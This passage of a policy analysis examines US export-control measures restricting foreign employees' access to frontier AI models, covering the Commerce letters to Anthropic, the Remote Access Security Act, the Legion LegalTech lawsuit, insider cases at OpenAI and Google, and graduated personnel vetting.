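Lutnick's letter treated both engineers the same way. A letter limited to the weights would have had a firmer legal basis and spared ordinary customers, but its whole burden would have fallen on foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that even a short ban of that kind could shut out the researchers best able to fix the model. The June letter carried the same risk, because until 30 June its terms barred a foreign safety researcher from testing the new filter on Fable 5 without a licence.

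### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving Commerce the power it seems to lack. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, where it remained in August.

The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The person does not have to be abroad, so a foreign engineer in California who queries a model on a server in Virginia would appear to qualify. The bill could therefore affect a lab's staff as well as its customers.

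Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

BIS's behaviour since June also suggests some caution. In November it addressed remote access to chips by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips when a party to the deal knows they will go into a data centre serving companies from China and certain other countries above a set amount of computing power. It did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule narrows the older position without entirely overturning it.

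### The lawsuit and other labs

On 23 June, Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sued the United States over the order in a federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, builds litigation technology. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement.

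Legion also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, protects from certain controls. This claim looks weaker, because Lutnick did not rely on that statute and the Harvard essay notes that the EAR have no equivalent limit. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the EAR's exclusion for published software, but that would be difficult to apply to the weights, which the company has never released to the public.

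It is unclear whether the case is still pending. A week after the filing, Commerce gave Legion most of what it wanted, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce has never given up the power it claimed and could send the same letter again.

No other AI lab is publicly known to have received such a letter, but the letters are private, so this is weak evidence that none has. Commerce may not need to send many. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The president's June executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee in July that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer skipped that process, and that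 companies now understood this.

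## Would restricting foreign researchers protect US labs, and what would it cost?

Barring foreign persons from working on frontier models would probably prevent some thefts, but the ban would not apply to citizens or green-card holders, and US labs would lose researchers whom their rivals want to hire. The engineer in the best-known case of 2026 reportedly had a green card, so the deemed export rule would not have covered him. A better policy is to apply stricter checks to employees with more access, although this might not have caught him either.

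### The security case

A frontier lab's most valuable secrets are easy to steal. An employee with the right permissions can copy model weights like any other file, and may remember a training method without copying anything. Punishing the thief in court doesn't recover the secret, which is a good reason to vet people before giving them access.

Governments can also pressure their own citizens in ways that don't work on other people. They can offer a returning engineer a senior job, hold up a passport renewal or threaten relatives at home. The lab may not know about this, but US intelligence agencies might. BIS can consult those agencies on a licence application, so its decision can draw on information that no employer has.

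In the Department of Justice press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), FBI Director Kash Patel calls protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, promises to guard American intellectual property "from foreign threats", but neither official proposes restricting foreign employees.

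Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a proposal for screening lab staff, cites a report by The Information that some administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the president's executive order of 2 June 2026. Ten days later, Commerce imposed much the same restriction on Anthropic by letter.

The risk of pressure from abroad is a better reason to screen researchers for family and financial ties than for citizenship. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be as exposed to that pressure as a Chinese colleague on an H-1B visa, but the deemed export rule covers only the colleague. A Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California may be less exposed than either.

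### The OpenAI case

On 30 September 2026, a specialist security team sweeping an executive conference room at OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors allege that he hid the device in toilet paper and had no authority to use the room.

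Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations and faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. In late November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). His trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

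The evidence of a foreign connection is disputed. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a motion in which the defence says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete.

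Alfozan's lawyers say he has been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. If he was a permanent resident, he was not a foreign person under the EAR, so OpenAI needed no licence to show him controlled technology, and a ban on foreign persons would not have removed him from his job.

The rule would have failed partly because of his immigration status, but perhaps more because a licence governs what an employer chooses to show an employee, and OpenAI never chose to let Alfozan hear those meetings. The company found the device by searching the room. It says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

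### The Google case

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, fits the security argument better. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then founded his own company. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

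A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August, a judge threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge acquitted him of the espionage charges because the evidence did not prove he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The theft conviction stands. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing it in October, when the State Department sanctioned his business network.

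It is unclear whether the deemed export rule covered Ding. Press accounts describe him as a Chinese citizen, but he could also have held a green card, which would have exempted him. Even if he was on a temporary visa, Google would have needed a licence only for files containing technology controlled for export to China. Since October 2022, BIS has exempted staff in the United States from the main controls on advanced chip technology.

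A check at hiring might not have helped either, since Ding made his contacts with the Chinese companies while he was at Google. A company can monitor a year of uploads to a personal account, whoever the employee is.

Two prosecutions can't show how often foreign or American employees steal secrets. The judge called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and a competent agent may never be prosecuted. That possibility supports caution about insiders in general, but it doesn't indicate whether those who go undetected are foreign or American.

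### How many researchers would a ban affect?

Opponents of restrictions often say that about 70 percent of top AI researchers are foreign. Such figures appear in the Just Security proposal and in two essays, *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) and *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Most of them come from studies by two research groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and MacroPolo, and the studies count different people.

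| Share | People counted | Meaning of "foreign" | Date | Study and where cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Leading AI researchers based in the US | Born or educated abroad | July 2023 | CSET, in Just Security |
| 38% | Authors at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences | Undergraduate education in China | 2024 | MacroPolo, in Just Security |
| More than two-thirds | Top-tier AI researchers working in the US | Trained abroad | Cited in 2026 | MacroPolo, in Graylin and Rosenwasser |
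| About 72% | Elite AI researchers | Undergraduate degree from outside the US | Cited in 2025 | Unnamed estimates, in Kraus |

None of these studies counts foreign persons as the law defines them. Someone who earned a first degree in Beijing, came to California for a doctorate and became a US citizen ten years ago is foreign by every definition in the table, but is allowed to see controlled technology without a licence.

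Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the effect of a ban when they conclude that it would bar most of the labs' engineers from accessing their own models. They put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs at up to 70 percent, though Just Security notes that company-level figures are not public. The share on temporary visas must be lower, perhaps much lower. Each lab could calculate that share from its personnel records, and the result would be more useful to policymakers than any published figure.

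There is even less evidence on whether Chinese-trained researchers stay. According to Just Security, MacroPolo found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That can hardly be true of the whole field, since so many of them work for DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so the figure probably describes a narrower group. It also covers only one point in time, and measuring how many stay would require following the same people for several years.

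### What restrictions would cost

Immigrants have done a great deal of the work behind American AI. Kraus notes that six of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, were born outside the United States. He also cites an Institute for Progress finding that 60 percent of the US-based companies on the Forbes "AI 50" list of promising startups had at least one immigrant co-founder.

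The number of people a new restriction would drive away is harder to estimate. In a 2021 survey, 69 percent of US-based AI researchers called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good research. A later survey asked international students about a proposed four-year limit on student stays. Among those planning to finish a doctorate and remain in the country, 18 percent said they definitely would not have come under such a rule, and another 31 percent said they probably would not have. But people don't always do what they say in surveys, and Kraus acknowledges that early data for 2025 suggested a milder effect on student enrolment than some observers had expected.

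No published figures appear to show that the June letter changed hiring or departures at any lab. Just Security cites a report in The Information that the letter revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the Chinese lab Z.ai responded the day after Anthropic shut its models down by releasing an open model and promoting it as free of borders, though this is evidence about customers rather than staff. Anthropic's foreign staff regained Mythos 5 after two weeks, too soon for many people to have changed jobs, and a longer ban could have had a larger effect.

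A ban on existing staff could also cause some of the leakage it is supposed to prevent. A researcher on a visa who loses access to a lab's models after three years there may go home, and her best offer might then come from a rival in Beijing that could never have hired her away from San Francisco. She will remember much of what she learned, and since 2016 the EAR have not treated her use of that knowledge abroad as a release.

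Kraus adds that China is so close behind that copying can help it only to a limited extent. This argument is fairly persuasive for ordinary training methods, but less so for the weights of a model with strong offensive cyber abilities, because a hostile government that had the weights even a few months early could do serious damage.

### Three policies compared

| Policy | Whom it would stop | Whom it would miss | Main cost |
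|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude foreign persons | Everyone on a temporary visa, honest or not | Citizens and green-card holders | Loss of the researchers |
| Individual licences | Visa holders about whom the government knows something worrying | Citizens, green-card holders and people recruited after approval | Delay, and work the person can't do meanwhile |
| Technology control plan with graduated vetting | People with risky ties or suspicious activity in sensitive jobs | Insiders who hide their ties, and people who steal what their job doesn't let them reach | Monitoring, and intrusive checks on a few |

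Excluding foreign researchers is the simplest policy to run. It would stop a Chinese intelligence officer who entered on a work visa, but it would also keep out a Canadian safety researcher. It makes most sense for a few tasks where a single leak would be disastrous and the lab can find other people to do the work.

Individual licences are more precise, but they currently have little to apply to. Private model weights have had no entry of their own since November 2026, so BIS would have to write a new control or send more letters to individual companies. It would also have more applications to process. If five labs each had 400 visa holders who needed a licence, they would file 2,000 applications, about 7 percent of the number BIS processed in 2025. This would probably lengthen the average wait, which is already two months.

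### How graduated vetting would work

A technology control plan is a company's written set of rules for access to controlled technology. Under BIS guidance, the plan should include management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security proposes that AI labs adapt these plans and vet foreign employees more closely when their access could do more harm.

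**A product engineer** builds features on a released model and doesn't handle weights or raw safety evaluations. The lab would confirm the engineer's immigration status and check their name against government lists of restricted people. A Chinese citizen and a Norwegian would go through the same steps and could both start work. Most of a lab's staff would need only these two checks.

**A biological-risk evaluator** asks an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards off, for help with dangerous pathogens. The lab would look at the evaluator's "substantive contacts" in certain countries, a test found in both the EAR and the weapons-export rules (ITAR). The test covers regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The lab would also check each evaluation's subject against the Commerce Control List. It would log prompts and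 answers too, because a model can produce controlled information that never existed as a stored file.

**An engineer who can copy weights** would face the closest scrutiny. Just Security suggests adapting the government's security clearance guidelines, which weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other factors. The engineer would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the lab would keep checking for as long as the engineer had access. The lab could also require a second person to approve any copy. No export control now in force requires a lab to do this for weights, but a lab that believes its weights are worth stealing has reason to do it anyway.

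The plan places little burden on most employees and strict controls on the few who could do the most harm, but it would not address every risk. Alfozan's public profiles described him as an engineering lead on OpenAI's Agents Platform. If that work gave him no access to weights or dangerous evaluations, he would probably have gone through only the lightest checks. Physical security is the part of a control plan that applies to his case.

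The Just Security proposal also deals mainly with vetting foreign persons. A lab that followed it exactly would skip the deeper checks for a green-card holder or citizen with the same access. The lab would do better to vet everyone who can copy weights, whatever their status, and use nationality only to decide whether export law requires a licence.

### Obstacles to vetting

Many frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies to background reports by outside investigators. An employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and give the candidate the right to request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because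 a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive jobs. Either change would remove a protection. If an investigator confuses a researcher who has a common Chinese name with someone else, the researcher can correct the mistake only if they learn of it, so a secret recommendation should come with some form of appeal.

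Federal discrimination law limits how a lab chooses whom to vet. An employer can restrict access by immigration status where export law requires it. Otherwise, the Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and most green-card holders because of their citizenship status, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by national origin. A lab that questions only its Chinese-born staff about relatives abroad risks a lawsuit. Asking everyone in the role the same questions is safer.

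ITAR is a harder obstacle for Chinese citizens because the State Department has a policy of refusing licences to share weapons-related technical data with them. A lab can't always tell beforehand whether a model's answer will come under the EAR or ITAR. Just Security concludes that labs may have to keep Chinese citizens out of evaluations designed to draw out weapons-related answers, while letting them use the models for other work. This would exclude researchers by nationality, but only from a few tasks.

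### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

A week before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to Just Security, it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". This help addresses the best argument for licensing, because a lab could benefit from what the intelligence agencies know without waiting for BIS to approve each employee.

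Just Security still treated this help as a promise after the Anthropic dispute had ended, and it is unclear whether any agency has since vetted a lab employee. Labs will have a strong reason to use the service if the agencies answer within a week and vet citizens as well as visa holders. If the agencies take months or vet only foreign staff, the service will in effect be a licensing system.

### Deemed exports as a precedent for a treaty

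Some advocates of an international agreement against dangerous AI research see deemed exports as a precedent, because US law already requires permission for some conversations between colleagues. The precedent is useful but narrow, since the EAR exclude published work and fundamental research and allow US citizens to share controlled technology freely with one another inside the country. An agreement to stop dangerous research would have to go much further, binding those citizens too and probably restricting what they publish.
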